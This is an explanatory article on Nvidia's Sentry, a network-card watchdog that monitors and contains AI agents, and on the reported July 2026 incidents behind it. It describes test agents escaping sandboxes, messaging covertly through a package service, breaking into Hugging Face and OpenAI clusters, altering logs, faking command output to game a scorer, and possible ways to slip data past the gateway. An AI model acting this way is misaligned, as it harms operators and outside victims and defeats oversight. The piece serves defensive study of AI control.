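# Nvidia Sentry: a hardware watchdog for AI agents

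## What Sentry is and the terms needed to follow it

Nvidia Sentry is security software that monitors AI agents and limits what they can reach. It runs on BlueField-4, a programmable network card from the US chip company Nvidia. The card has its own processor, memory and operating system, so Sentry works outside the computer on which the agent runs. Sentry watches the network traffic between the agent and everything beyond that computer, especially traffic to and from the agent's AI model. It also reads the computer's memory to see what is running. If an agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or cut the agent off.

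An AI agent here means a system in which an AI model uses tools, data and services to carry out a task over many steps. Nvidia announced Sentry on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into systems they had no permission to enter. Most public information about Sentry comes from Nvidia's posts and press releases, or from trade reporters who repeat them.

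### One step of an agent's work

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its nightly sales report is wrong. The agent has two main pieces. One is the model, which takes in text and produces text. The other is an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness; it passes text to the model and acts on the replies. The harness runs on the host, meaning the computer together with its operating system. Within the host it sits in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. A single step then goes roughly like this:

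1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the task, a record of the work so far and a list of the available tools. The prompt leaves the host through the network card and travels to the machines that run the model.
2. The model replies with text. Part of the reply is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, in this case a query to the sales database. The model's part in the step ends there.
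3. The harness carries out the call. The database is on another machine, so the query has to leave the sandbox, pass the checks of OpenShell (Nvidia's software for sandboxing agents on the host) and go out through the network card.
4. The database's answer comes back the same way. The harness adds it to the record, and the next step starts with a longer prompt.

In Nvidia's design, BlueField-4 is that network card. A diagram in Nvidia's October post on its OpenShell Reference Architecture (Nvidia, 2026) shows the harness inside OpenShell on the left, the model on the right, and BlueField-4 with Sentry between them. Another line connects the card to "tools and knowledge". The model's box contains the logos of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others as well as Nvidia's own, so the design is not limited to Nvidia's models.

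The prompt, the reply and the database query all cross the card, where Sentry can inspect them, but a command that stays on the host does not cross it. If the model had asked the harness to run a script on a file in the sandbox, nothing would have left the computer until the harness included the result in its next prompt, and a compromised harness could omit or falsify that result. This is one reason for Sentry to read the host's memory as well as its traffic.

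### Host, card and trust domain

A card like BlueField-4 is called a data processing unit, or DPU. Nvidia's product page for DOCA, its software platform for BlueField, defines a DPU as a programmable processor that offloads, accelerates and isolates work such as networking, security and storage from a server's main CPU. Isolation is the function that matters for Sentry. A DPU runs its own operating system and can apply rules that the host did not set, whereas an ordinary network card takes its instructions from the host's operating system.

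Engineers describe this separation in terms of trust domains, which are sets of hardware and software protected from interference by anything outside them. The host and the card are separate trust domains, even though they sit in the same server. An agent that gains administrator rights on the host may be able to alter any software there, including its own sandbox, but those rights should give it no control over the card. Nvidia (2026) claims in its October post that Sentry is "trusted even when host resources can't be trusted". This holds only if the card itself is secure and configured to refuse the host's commands.

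The company in the example would usually rely on attestation to check that its card is running the real Sentry and not a version that an intruder has modified. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. In a typical scheme, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and signs the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip. Another party then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. This can establish that the software is the expected version, but that version may still have flaws.

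Two more terms, "out-of-band" and "inline", describe where software sits, and the same software can be both. Software is out-of-band when it runs outside the host, so that the host cannot alter or disable it. It is inline when it sits on the path of the traffic, so that it can stop a request before the request arrives. Sentry's traffic gateway, DOCA Tower, is both, because it runs on the card and the agent's requests have to pass through it. Its memory reader, DOCA Argus, is out-of-band but not inline, so it can reveal a suspicious process only after the process has started. Nvidia's material does not use the terms quite consistently. A summary at the top of the October post on Sentry describes AI models that classify an agent's communications "inline or out of band", where "out of band" seems to mean only that the analysis happens off the traffic's path.

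### Which machine does what

The reference architecture divides the work among three families of Nvidia hardware. According to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026), Vera Rubin systems run the AI models; Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, run the harness, its tools and OpenShell; and BlueField-4 cards run Sentry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, summarized this arrangement for agents as "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField".

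In the sales example, the prompt starts on a Vera CPU, crosses a BlueField-4 card and ends at a Vera Rubin system. In a 2026 post on DOCA security, Nvidia lists BlueField-4 in the compute trays of the Vera Rubin NVL72 (its rack-sized system for running models) and the Vera CPU racks, and in its storage systems.

Some traffic in such an installation does not cross a card, however. According to WWT, a company that designs and installs data-centre systems, the NVLink connections that join GPUs within a rack bypass the DPU. InfiniBand, a separate network that some operators use for training large models, does not pass through BlueField-4 either, although Argus still collects metadata about it. All Ethernet traffic between racks does cross a BlueField-4. That may be enough for Sentry, because prompts from an agent on a Vera CPU rack have to leave that rack to reach a model on another. But the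 agent traffic Sentry can monitor depends on the wiring, so a site that ran agents and models in the same rack would need to check which route the prompts took.

Some of Nvidia's performance figures for this arrangement describe the Vera CPU, and others describe Sentry. In results that Nvidia published, CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured sandboxes starting more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading x86 processor (the type that Intel and AMD make), and agents completing their working loop 1.8 times as fast. For Sentry, Nvidia claims an increase in agent capacity of "up to 20%", which Pogorelec reports as a company statement with no supporting measurement. Offloading is a plausible mechanism, since moving security work to the card leaves more of the CPU free for agents. Nvidia also claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds.

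### How Sentry came about

The oldest part of Sentry is Argus, which Nvidia introduced in late April 2025, at the time of the RSA security conference, to detect attacks on AI workloads. Nvidia called it "agentless", a confusing word in hindsight. In security jargon, an agent is a monitoring program that administrators install on the host, and Argus doesn't need one. Nvidia said Argus focused on "well-known threat actors", meaning intruders, and treated AI agents mainly as something to protect.

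OpenShell followed at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (Waters, 2026) presented it as a way to address the problem of trusting agents in business, with policy-based guardrails for security, networking and privacy. The software ran on the host and had no watchdog on a separate card.

By the middle of 2026 Nvidia had begun to treat agents as a possible source of harm in their own right. At the start of June it added security controls to a storage platform based on BlueField-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA adds security features to Vera BlueField-4 STX*). DOCA Vault governs which files an AI workload may open, DOCA Flow isolates network traffic, and Argus shows what agents are doing. In its post on DOCA security, Nvidia wrote of defending data centres from "increasingly privileged agents". The announcement also claimed threat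 detection up to 1,000 times faster than existing agentless products, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX*. Nvidia had used the same multiple for Argus a year earlier, so the figure predates Sentry and does not measure its performance.

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell on Vera CPUs with Sentry on BlueField-4. In the launch post, Nvidia (2026) described Sentry as an "independent watchdog" in separate hardware. On 21 October, at GTC Berlin, the company announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a larger design that includes Sentry as a component and adds the systems for running models.

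Nvidia's description of Sentry changed between those two dates, though the hardware and its basic job stayed the same. At the launch, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) called Sentry an optional hardware layer, and *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) described it as a layer for organisations that need additional protection. In October, Nvidia defined Sentry as a "security software framework", named Tower as its gateway and Argus as its memory reader, and listed it as part of the architecture.

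The description of where the card sits also became firmer. According to Abinaya's report of the launch, BlueField-4 *can* sit between an agent and its model, and Nvidia's launch material claims that the card is on the node's only path to the model specifically in its Vera Rubin POD, a multi-rack installation. The October definition has Sentry controlling "the agent's only path to the model", without stating any such condition. The condition still applies, because installing Sentry does not create a single path to the model; that depends on how the particular system is built and configured.

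### What is optional, open and available

OpenShell works without Sentry, which needs a BlueField-4. OpenShell is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify the code, and Nvidia distributes it through GitHub. The word "open" in the name of the September platform therefore describes OpenShell and its policy framework, and may not cover Sentry's own code. Mascellino reports that OpenShell can extend to Arm and Intel processors. According to Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, the wider architecture supports Linux, Kubernetes and Windows, and can run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

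Nvidia says that the reference architecture is "available now". A reference architecture is a design that specifies which parts to use and how to connect them, and Pogorelec writes in the same report that hardware makers and cloud providers "are building the infrastructure needed to run it". Nvidia's DOCA page offers developers a software kit to download and a catalogue of ready-made containers, including Argus, which are packaged programs that run directly on the card. For Sentry as a whole, the page has no download, price or release date, only an invitation to talk to a specialist. A company with BlueField cards can therefore try Argus today, but would have to ask Nvidia's sales staff or a supplier for the complete product.

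The figure of more than 100 partners refers to the platform, and the wording used to describe their involvement implies little commitment. Mascellino says the organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SAP and ServiceNow, are "working with" the platform, while Abinaya says they are backing the initiative. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google were missing from the list on launch day. All three appeared in the October announcement, but as companies whose agents a business can run on OpenShell infrastructure, which does not show that any of them uses Sentry to contain its own agents.

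The more concrete uses that Nvidia and its partners describe mostly involve OpenShell. Salesforce has connected it to Slack, so that staff can review an agent's activity and approve or refuse its requests for more permissions. The banks BBVA and Santander are "exploring" the reference architecture. In a press release of 1 December 2026, Nvidia named ten US organisations that have adopted OpenShell, including Databricks, IBM, Palantir and Perplexity. On the same day, Delgado (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* that OpenShell was coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and to a desktop agent from ServiceNow. None of this implies the use of a BlueField card, let alone Sentry.

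One integration, ServiceNow's AI Passport, comes closer. Nvidia says it lets a business revoke an agent's access "across software and hardware within seconds". The mention of hardware suggests a link to BlueField, but Pogorelec does not name Sentry when describing the feature.

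## Why Nvidia puts the watchdog outside the agent's computer

### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that summer that agents had also exceeded their limits. When Nvidia launched Sentry in September, it cited such reports as the reason agents need "independent security controls". OpenAI's case is the most useful for testing that reasoning because the company published a long technical report and gave three outside researchers access to the agents' records.

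The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet. Some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

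On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in the package service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

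According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. They went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in less than 13 hours.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own machines. On 9 July two agents, working independently, gained root access (full administrator control) on the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. On 19 July other agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to gain root access on a server and move on to connected machines. The same day, in a different test run, agents became administrators of a research cluster using material that earlier agents had left behind. They reached credentials for the systems where OpenAI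 stores secrets and manages cloud identities, and they may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and the next day connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had already disclosed. It shut down the test, rebuilt the cluster and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and reports no effect on customer data or products. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the takeover of the cluster, so the account of that part comes only from OpenAI.

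### How OpenShell enforces policy on the host

Nvidia distinguishes behavioural controls, such as prompts, model training and the logic of the harness, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do. Nvidia argues that only infrastructure controls can provide a firm boundary, since behavioural controls depend on how the model behaves. It also argues that the harness is a particularly bad place for a guarantee because developers design it to be modified. OpenShell, Nvidia's infrastructure control on the host, consists of a gateway, a sandbox, a supervisor and a policy prover.

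The gateway creates a sandbox for the agent that was looking for the fault in the sales report, and applies the company's policy to that sandbox. The sandbox restricts which files the agent's programs can open and which processes they can run. When the agent queries the sales database, the query goes to the supervisor, which runs separately from the sandbox. The supervisor checks the query against the policy and controls the use of the database credentials, so the agent can use the database without holding a password that it could copy elsewhere.

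In its launch post for OpenShell, Nvidia describes a policy engine that checks each action by program, destination, method and path. A company could therefore let one database client read from an address but refuse the same request from a script the agent had just written. OpenShell denies whatever the policy does not allow. An agent that is refused can propose a change to the policy, but a person makes the final decision. The software logs every decision to allow or deny.

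The policy prover checks that a policy hasn't become too permissive as people approve one exception after another. An organisation sets a ceiling, which is the most that any policy may permit, and the prover checks that every action a policy allows is also allowed by the ceiling. Nvidia calls this formal verification, which means establishing a property by mathematical proof instead of by trying examples. The proof doesn't show that the ceiling is sensible. If the ceiling lets agents export customer records, a policy that allows this will pass.

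Nvidia has slightly changed how it describes OpenShell's components since launch. The launch post named a "privacy router", which decides whether a prompt goes to a model on a company's own hardware or to an outside one, and did not mention a supervisor. In another introductory post, which described OpenShell as an "early preview", Nvidia said the gateway evaluates actions before they reach the host, but in the October design the supervisor checks outbound requests.

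This design can stop many of the ordinary ways an agent does damage. Suppose the sales agent opens a spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction from an attacker to send customer records to an outside address. The model may well follow the instruction, but if the address is not in the policy, the supervisor blocks the request. The agent also cannot read files outside its sandbox or grant itself new permissions. Nvidia says that an agent cannot override these policies "even if compromised".

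That phrase covers a compromised agent but not a compromised host. OpenShell's isolation relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. If an agent gains control of the kernel, it can read files outside the sandbox, take credentials from the supervisor's memory, or replace the supervisor with a program that approves everything. A gateway on the same machine is exposed in the same way. Nothing on the host would then enforce the written policy, even if the policy itself were sound. The agents that took over an OpenAI server on 19 July exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel.

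### The argument for a separate monitor

An AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's September launch post lists five principles behind the Open Agent Safety Platform:

- verifiable policy
- out-of-band enforcement
- control of the path to the model
- authority that scales with the visibility of the agent's reasoning
- responsibility shared among AI labs, businesses and hardware providers

The policy prover is meant to make policy verifiable. Scaling authority with visibility presumably means letting an agent do more when its operators can follow the reasoning behind its actions. The principles that require something like Sentry are out-of-band enforcement and control of the path to the model.

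A separate list of five design rules, in Nvidia's post on the agent stack, is more general. No model, agent or tool may grant itself authority; the authoritative policy belongs in a layer beneath them; that layer checks every effect on the outside world; credentials are narrow and short-lived; and operators isolate each agent, so that they can revoke its access, recover from damage and keep the record. A company could follow all of these with OpenShell alone, on one computer. The case for a second computer needs a further argument, which Nvidia makes in pieces across several posts. Put in order, it runs as follows:

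1. A capable agent with enough time may gain control of its host.
2. Whoever controls the host can alter, disable or mislead any monitor that runs there.
3. Control of the host does not bring control of a BlueField card.
4. So at least one monitor should run on the card, where it can go on working after the host has fallen.

The July incidents strongly support the claim that agents can take over a host, since several did so within days and by different routes. Nvidia's own software has had weaknesses of this type. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) that let software escape from its container. Tighter isolation has not removed the problem. When OpenAI later had its strongest models attack its improved defences, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines,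 according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

There is also direct evidence that agents will interfere with records they can reach. The reporters Satter and Seetharaman note that one in five of the agents in the independent investigation "expressed clear interest" in manipulating evidence. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing that investigation, writes that agents altered some activity logs within their reach. The investigators read transcripts from a different source, which they did not see any agent alter. This roughly fits Nvidia's argument, since the agents could reach the altered logs but not the source of the transcripts. It is weaker evidence about security monitors, because most of the agents' efforts went into fooling an automatic scorer and few seemed intended to deceive people.

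The best evidence for keeping controls outside the agent's machine may be a small incident on 9 July. One of the agents with root access on its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Root access was evidently not enough to remove a restriction that OpenAI enforced outside the machine. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, which the restriction allowed it to use.

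OpenAI reached a similar conclusion to Nvidia's. Its report recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal, because it assumes agents will attack the controls. OpenAI now places risky workloads behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, and is adding measures to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. This reasoning supports having a monitor beyond the host's control, but none of it requires a BlueField card. A firewall on another machine is also outside the host, and so is the software that runs virtual machines, as long as the agent has taken over only the virtual machine. Nvidia also argues that a card sits on the server's own network connection and can read the server's memory, which a distant firewall cannot do.

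### What separation does not fix

A tamper-proof monitor may still be wrong, or people may ignore it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, another team found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The team took the service offline, closed the route they had identified and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Both alerts reached people who misjudged what they meant, and moving the monitoring tool to a separate processor would not have prevented that.

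Separating a monitor from the agent also doesn't ensure that the monitor receives true information. More than 7% of the transcripts in the independent investigation contained false output, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The instances the investigators found were small and easy to notice. OpenAI says that no such attempt affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigation's finding and OpenAI's statement can both be correct if the logs recorded exactly what the agents' machines sent, but the machines sent something false. Traffic from a compromised host can be false in the same way, so Sentry also gets information from the host's memory.

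Moving the monitor off the host also makes it harder to see the context of a request. Software on the host can identify which program made the request, which file it had just opened and which person approved it. A monitor on the card has to infer this from traffic and memory, or get it from OpenShell, which makes it depend on the host again. OpenAI is adding more sensors to its hosts and more controls outside them, which suggests that it sees value in both. Nvidia acknowledges in its post on the agent stack that infrastructure enforcement gives repeatable decisions, but "policy can still be wrong". Harmful actions that the policy permits are the hardest case for a monitor in either place.

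Some of the remedies that OpenAI considers most promising do not depend on where a monitor sits. It estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the harness and instructions that its customers use. OpenAI produced both figures in its own tests after the incident, and it had improved its methods for reviewing reasoning with that incident in mind, so the figures may overstate how well the remedies work. Still, they show that the agents' inclination to break out could change. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents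 as agents grow more capable. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### How much of July a watchdog like Sentry could have covered

The analysis below is an inference from OpenAI's account and Nvidia's description of Sentry. It assumes that OpenAI had put a BlueField-4 card in every relevant server, that all traffic between agents and models crossed those cards, and that someone had written suitable rules.

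Sentry would have been most useful once agents had taken over their machines. An agent with root access on its host could have disabled OpenShell, but it would still have needed the model to decide what to do next. If Sentry had detected the takeover, perhaps from an unfamiliar process in the host's memory, it could have stopped the agent by cutting its connection to the model. This would have worked even during the agent's attack on Hugging Face, because the model directing the attack was running at OpenAI. Programs that agents had already planted on Hugging Face's servers would have kept running, but without new instructions from that agent. About 700 agents were involved, and Sentry would have had to cut off most of them, because any that remained could have picked up the work from the shared messages.

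The message board is a harder case. Every message went to a service that the agents had permission to use, and many would have looked like routine requests for software. If Sentry could read the contents of those requests, a rule that allowed downloads but blocked creating new directories might have prevented the July board. OpenShell could have enforced the same rule on the host, so the separate card would have mattered only after an agent had defeated OpenShell. The main obstacle was that OpenAI had not expected agents to use a package service to talk to each other. A rule has to come from someone who has thought of the behaviour or from a detector that recognises it as unusual.

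Much the same applies to the agents' route to the internet. The package service made the outbound connections for them, so a card in an agent's server would have handled only a request to an approved internal address. A card in the package service's server could have inspected the outbound connection, but it would have needed a list of permitted destinations strict enough to exclude the sites the agents used. Such a list might also have blocked some packages the service was meant to fetch.

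Sentry would probably have helped least against the administrator access of 19 July. Those agents forged credentials that OpenAI's systems accepted as genuine, then gave orders to a cluster through its normal management interface. A monitor that only checked for valid credentials would have let the requests through, but one that looked for unusual behaviour might have flagged them. The alert that finally exposed the agents came from a tool that had detected odd calls to OpenAI's identity systems. The cluster also ran on a managed cloud service, where OpenAI might not have controlled the network cards.

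An automatic quarantine could have replaced the human judgement that failed on 27 June, but only if it followed the right rule. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so quarantining every agent that scanned or attempted a break-in would have ended many legitimate runs. For uncontrolled or adversarial tests of this kind, Nvidia recommends blocking all communication by default and quarantining violators automatically. That would make violations easier to define, since an agent could attack only its assigned target. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the package service counted as part of the test.

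## How Sentry checks the agent's network traffic

DOCA Tower is the gateway that applies a company's rules to an agent's traffic in both directions. It can block a request on its way to a database and inspect what a model sends back. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy that cloud companies use to route and filter traffic between their services. A proxy accepts a connection from one side, opens a second connection to the other, and passes messages between them if its rules permit.

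Nvidia's October post on Sentry describes Tower in outline. The details about decryption, the rule engine and the AI classifiers come from a summary at the top of the post. Nvidia generated that summary with an AI model and warns that it may be incomplete. Envoy's normal behaviour is a reasonable guide to how the parts work together.

### The route of a request

A request from an agent would pass through the card in these steps:

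1. The harness sends the request, and the host passes it to what looks like an ordinary network device. BlueField can supply that device, since Nvidia designed the card to present standard network and storage devices to the host. The packets therefore arrive on the card without any special software on the host.
2. The card directs the agent's packets to Tower. Tower is a transparent proxy, which means that the agent addresses its request to the model or database as usual and needs no proxy settings.
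3. Tower ends the encrypted connection from the host and so obtains the request as readable text.
4. Tower picks out the details that the rules depend on, such as the name of a tool.
5. A rule engine called Open Policy Agent compares those details with the company's rules and returns a decision.
6. If the rules allow the request, Tower encrypts it again and forwards it over its own connection to the destination. Otherwise Tower returns an error. Replies come back through Tower too.

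Sending a server's traffic through its card is an established practice. An Nvidia deployment guide for the previous generation, BlueField-3, explains how to set up the card as the server's router.

An ordinary web proxy can often judge a request by its address and headers, which come first. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026) explain in *Envoy* that agents' requests tend to carry the important details in the body. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, puts the tool's name in the body. If that name comes at the end, the proxy may have to hold the entire message in memory before it can decide. An agent could exhaust the proxy's memory by sending huge requests, so Envoy now limits the size of each request and can drop the largest ones when memory runs short.

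Open Policy Agent takes a structured description of a request from another program and checks it against written rules. Despite its name, it is not an AI agent, and the same description and rules always produce the same decision. Envoy has a standard way to consult an outside service like this, and Tower presumably uses it or something similar. Because the rules are separate from the proxy, security staff can change them without rebuilding the gateway.

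### What decryption requires and exposes

Most traffic to AI models uses an encryption protocol called TLS. When a program connects to a model provider, the provider's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular web address. The program accepts the certificate only if the signature traces back to an entry on its list of trusted authorities. TLS exists partly to expose anyone who sits between the program and the server. Tower sits between them, so the operator has to make the agent's computer accept it.

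The operator usually creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the host's trusted list, so that the proxy can issue a certificate for each address an agent contacts. Alternatively, the operator can give agents the address of an internal gateway for which it holds a genuine certificate, though the proxy is then no longer transparent. Some programs accept only one specific certificate and will not connect through Tower. If the operator exempts them from decryption, Tower can still block their traffic by address but cannot read it.

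OpenShell checks the path of each request, which TLS hides, so its supervisor presumably decrypts traffic on the host as well. If so, the supervisor would have to accept Tower's certificate, and the agent's own program would never receive it.

An intruder on the host gains little by removing the operator's authority from the trusted list, because the connections would fail. Encrypting the data before putting it into a request would work better, since Tower would remove the outer layer of encryption but could not read the data inside. This has limited use in traffic to a model, which must be able to interpret the prompt, but it would work with any approved destination that an accomplice can also read, such as a shared file store.

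Decryption lets the operator read everything in the agent's traffic, including source code, customer records and any password or access key that the host attaches to a request. If an employee asks an agent about a medical problem, Tower also has that conversation in readable form. Anyone who takes over the card gets the same access. An intruder who copied the certificate authority's private key could also impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the authority.

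### A rule for reading a customer database

Suppose a company keeps records of 40,000 customers and wants its sales agent to look up individual customers but never to export the list. The database offers three tools through MCP: *get_customer*, *search_customers* and *export_customers*. In plain pseudocode, the rule might be:

```
refuse every request unless a rule allows it

allow a request if
    sender       is  sales-agent
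    destination  is  customer-database
    tool         is  get_customer or search_customers
    row limit    is  at most 50
```

While looking for the fault in the sales report, the agent calls *search_customers* for the northern region with a limit of 20 rows. Tower decrypts the request and extracts the tool's name and the row limit. All four conditions hold, so Tower forwards the request and the database returns 20 records. Tower can also inspect the reply in case the database returns more than 20.

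Later the agent follows an instruction an attacker hid in a spreadsheet, and calls *export_customers* to copy the whole customer list. The sender and destination match the rule but the tool does not, so Sentry refuses the request by default and it never reaches the database.

Envoy can turn such a refusal into an MCP error with a readable explanation, as Avlasov and Hughberg describe. The explanation lets a well-behaved agent report the problem or ask for permission, but it also helps a misbehaving agent work out where the limits are. An agent could infer that a gateway exists from its first refusal, or from the authority named on a certificate, although Nvidia says that Sentry runs beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge".

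Avlasov and Hughberg give a similar example, in which an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub may use three read-only tools out of dozens. Both examples depend on a service that offers reading and exporting as separate tools. If the sales agent could write its own database queries, it would use the same command to look up one customer or all of them. The rule would then have to be based on the contents of the query or the number of rows in the reply.

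In the GitHub example, the agent proves its identity with a certificate, but an intruder who controls the host could use any identity whose key is stored there. Nvidia addresses this by adding runtime context, so a rule can also require that Sentry's memory reader has found approved, unaltered software on the host.

Even the permitted search copies customer data from the database into the agent's next prompt. If the model belongs to an outside provider, those 20 records go to another company. The operator has to decide whether that counts as an export and, if it does, write a second rule for traffic to the model.

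### AI models that classify the traffic

Written rules work when someone can specify in advance what an agent may do. For less predictable behaviour, Sentry uses specialised AI models that classify an agent's communications and look for drift from its normal behaviour. A classifier can work inline, holding the request until the check is done, or it can examine a copy afterwards. *vera bluefield 4 stx*, Lockwood's note on the security tools that Nvidia launched on 31 May 2026, describes a similar choice, in which the card can deny a request itself or notify an external security system.

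Tower works inline, as must any classifier that can hold up a request, although Nvidia's DOCA page advertises Sentry as "out-of-band" security. If Tower crashes, the operator must either let traffic through unchecked or cut every agent on that server off from its model.

An inline classifier delays each request it examines. If each check takes a tenth of a second and the classifier checks both the prompt and the reply, an agent that takes 200 steps of ten seconds each would finish 40 seconds late, a delay of 2%. Replies that arrive a few words at a time are harder to handle, because a classifier that needs the complete reply removes the benefit of streaming. For tool calls, the gateway could pass on most of the reply and hold back the end, since a harness normally cannot run an incomplete call.

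Classifying a copy of each request adds no delay, but the request has already been sent by the time the classifier finishes, and one request is enough to leak a password. This approach is better suited to harm that builds up over many requests, because stopping the agent partway prevents the rest of the harm. It also leaves time to run a larger classifier on a longer record. WWT lists 64 Arm processor cores, 128 GB of memory and no GPU for BlueField-4, so a large classifier would probably have to run on another machine.

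False alarms may limit inline classification more than delay does. Nvidia says one rack of Vera CPUs can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each agent sent a prompt every ten seconds and the classifier wrongly flagged one prompt in a thousand, it would raise about 95,000 false alarms a day. An inline classifier would block all of those legitimate requests, while one that ran afterwards would create an alert for someone to review each time. An operator could block only when the classifier is very confident, but then more harmful requests would get through.

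### How fast Envoy runs on the older card

The closest public evidence on Tower's speed concerns Envoy on BlueField-3 and comes from Tetrate, which sells Envoy-based software, including a gateway for AI agents. Its *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* compares two versions of the proxy on a card with 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory and a 400 Gb/s network port. The standard version does all its encryption in software on those cores. Tetrate's modified version moves the routine part to dedicated circuits in the card's network hardware.

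Other machines requested responses of fixed sizes, from 1 KB to 10 MB, and Tetrate measured Envoy's throughput. On one core with 5 MB responses, throughput rose from 6.6 to 13.6 Gb/s. The gains were smaller with all 16 cores, partly because the test network could carry only about 77 Gb/s.

The improvement was also smaller under conditions closer to Tower's. Throughput rose only slightly for sizes below about 500 KB. Most prompts would be smaller than that, since 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is roughly 400 KB of English text. The modified version still used 28% to 37% less processor time for responses of 100 to 500 KB, and its slowest responses arrived sooner.

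Inspecting message contents limited throughput more than encryption did. With 1 MB responses on one core, the hardware raised throughput by 46.7% when Envoy applied no extra filters, but by only 11.2% when it ran a web application firewall, which reads message bodies in software. If the hardware saved the same amount of work in both cases, the firewall roughly tripled the processing each response needed. Tower also has to read message bodies.

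Tower would have further overhead that Tetrate did not measure. Envoy generated the test responses itself, so there was no second encrypted connection to a model or database. The test also did not include Open Policy Agent or an AI classifier.

Nvidia says BlueField-4 has six times the computing power of BlueField-3, a figure WWT repeats, and twice the network bandwidth, at 800 Gb/s. The summary of Nvidia's September post claims real-time enforcement "at line speed", which would mean keeping up with all 800 Gb/s. Split across 64 cores, that is 12.5 Gb/s per core, close to the best result Tetrate got from a BlueField-3 core on much easier work. The card's hardware may well apply simple address rules at line speed, but it looks doubtful that the card could read every message body that fast.

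Agents' prompts may need much less bandwidth than that. If 11,000 agents each sent a 400 KB prompt every ten seconds, together they would generate about 3.5 Gb/s. Large file transfers would put far more strain on Tower.

### The "only path to the model"

Nvidia says that BlueField-4 sits on "the node's only path to the model" (a node is a single server). If so, even an agent with full control of its host has to pass Tower at every step.

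The claim is hardest to uphold when agents run in the same rack as the model. According to WWT, each compute tray in a Vera Rubin NVL72 contains two Vera CPUs, four Rubin GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. An agent on one of those CPUs could send a prompt to a model on the GPUs in the same tray without the prompt crossing any network card.

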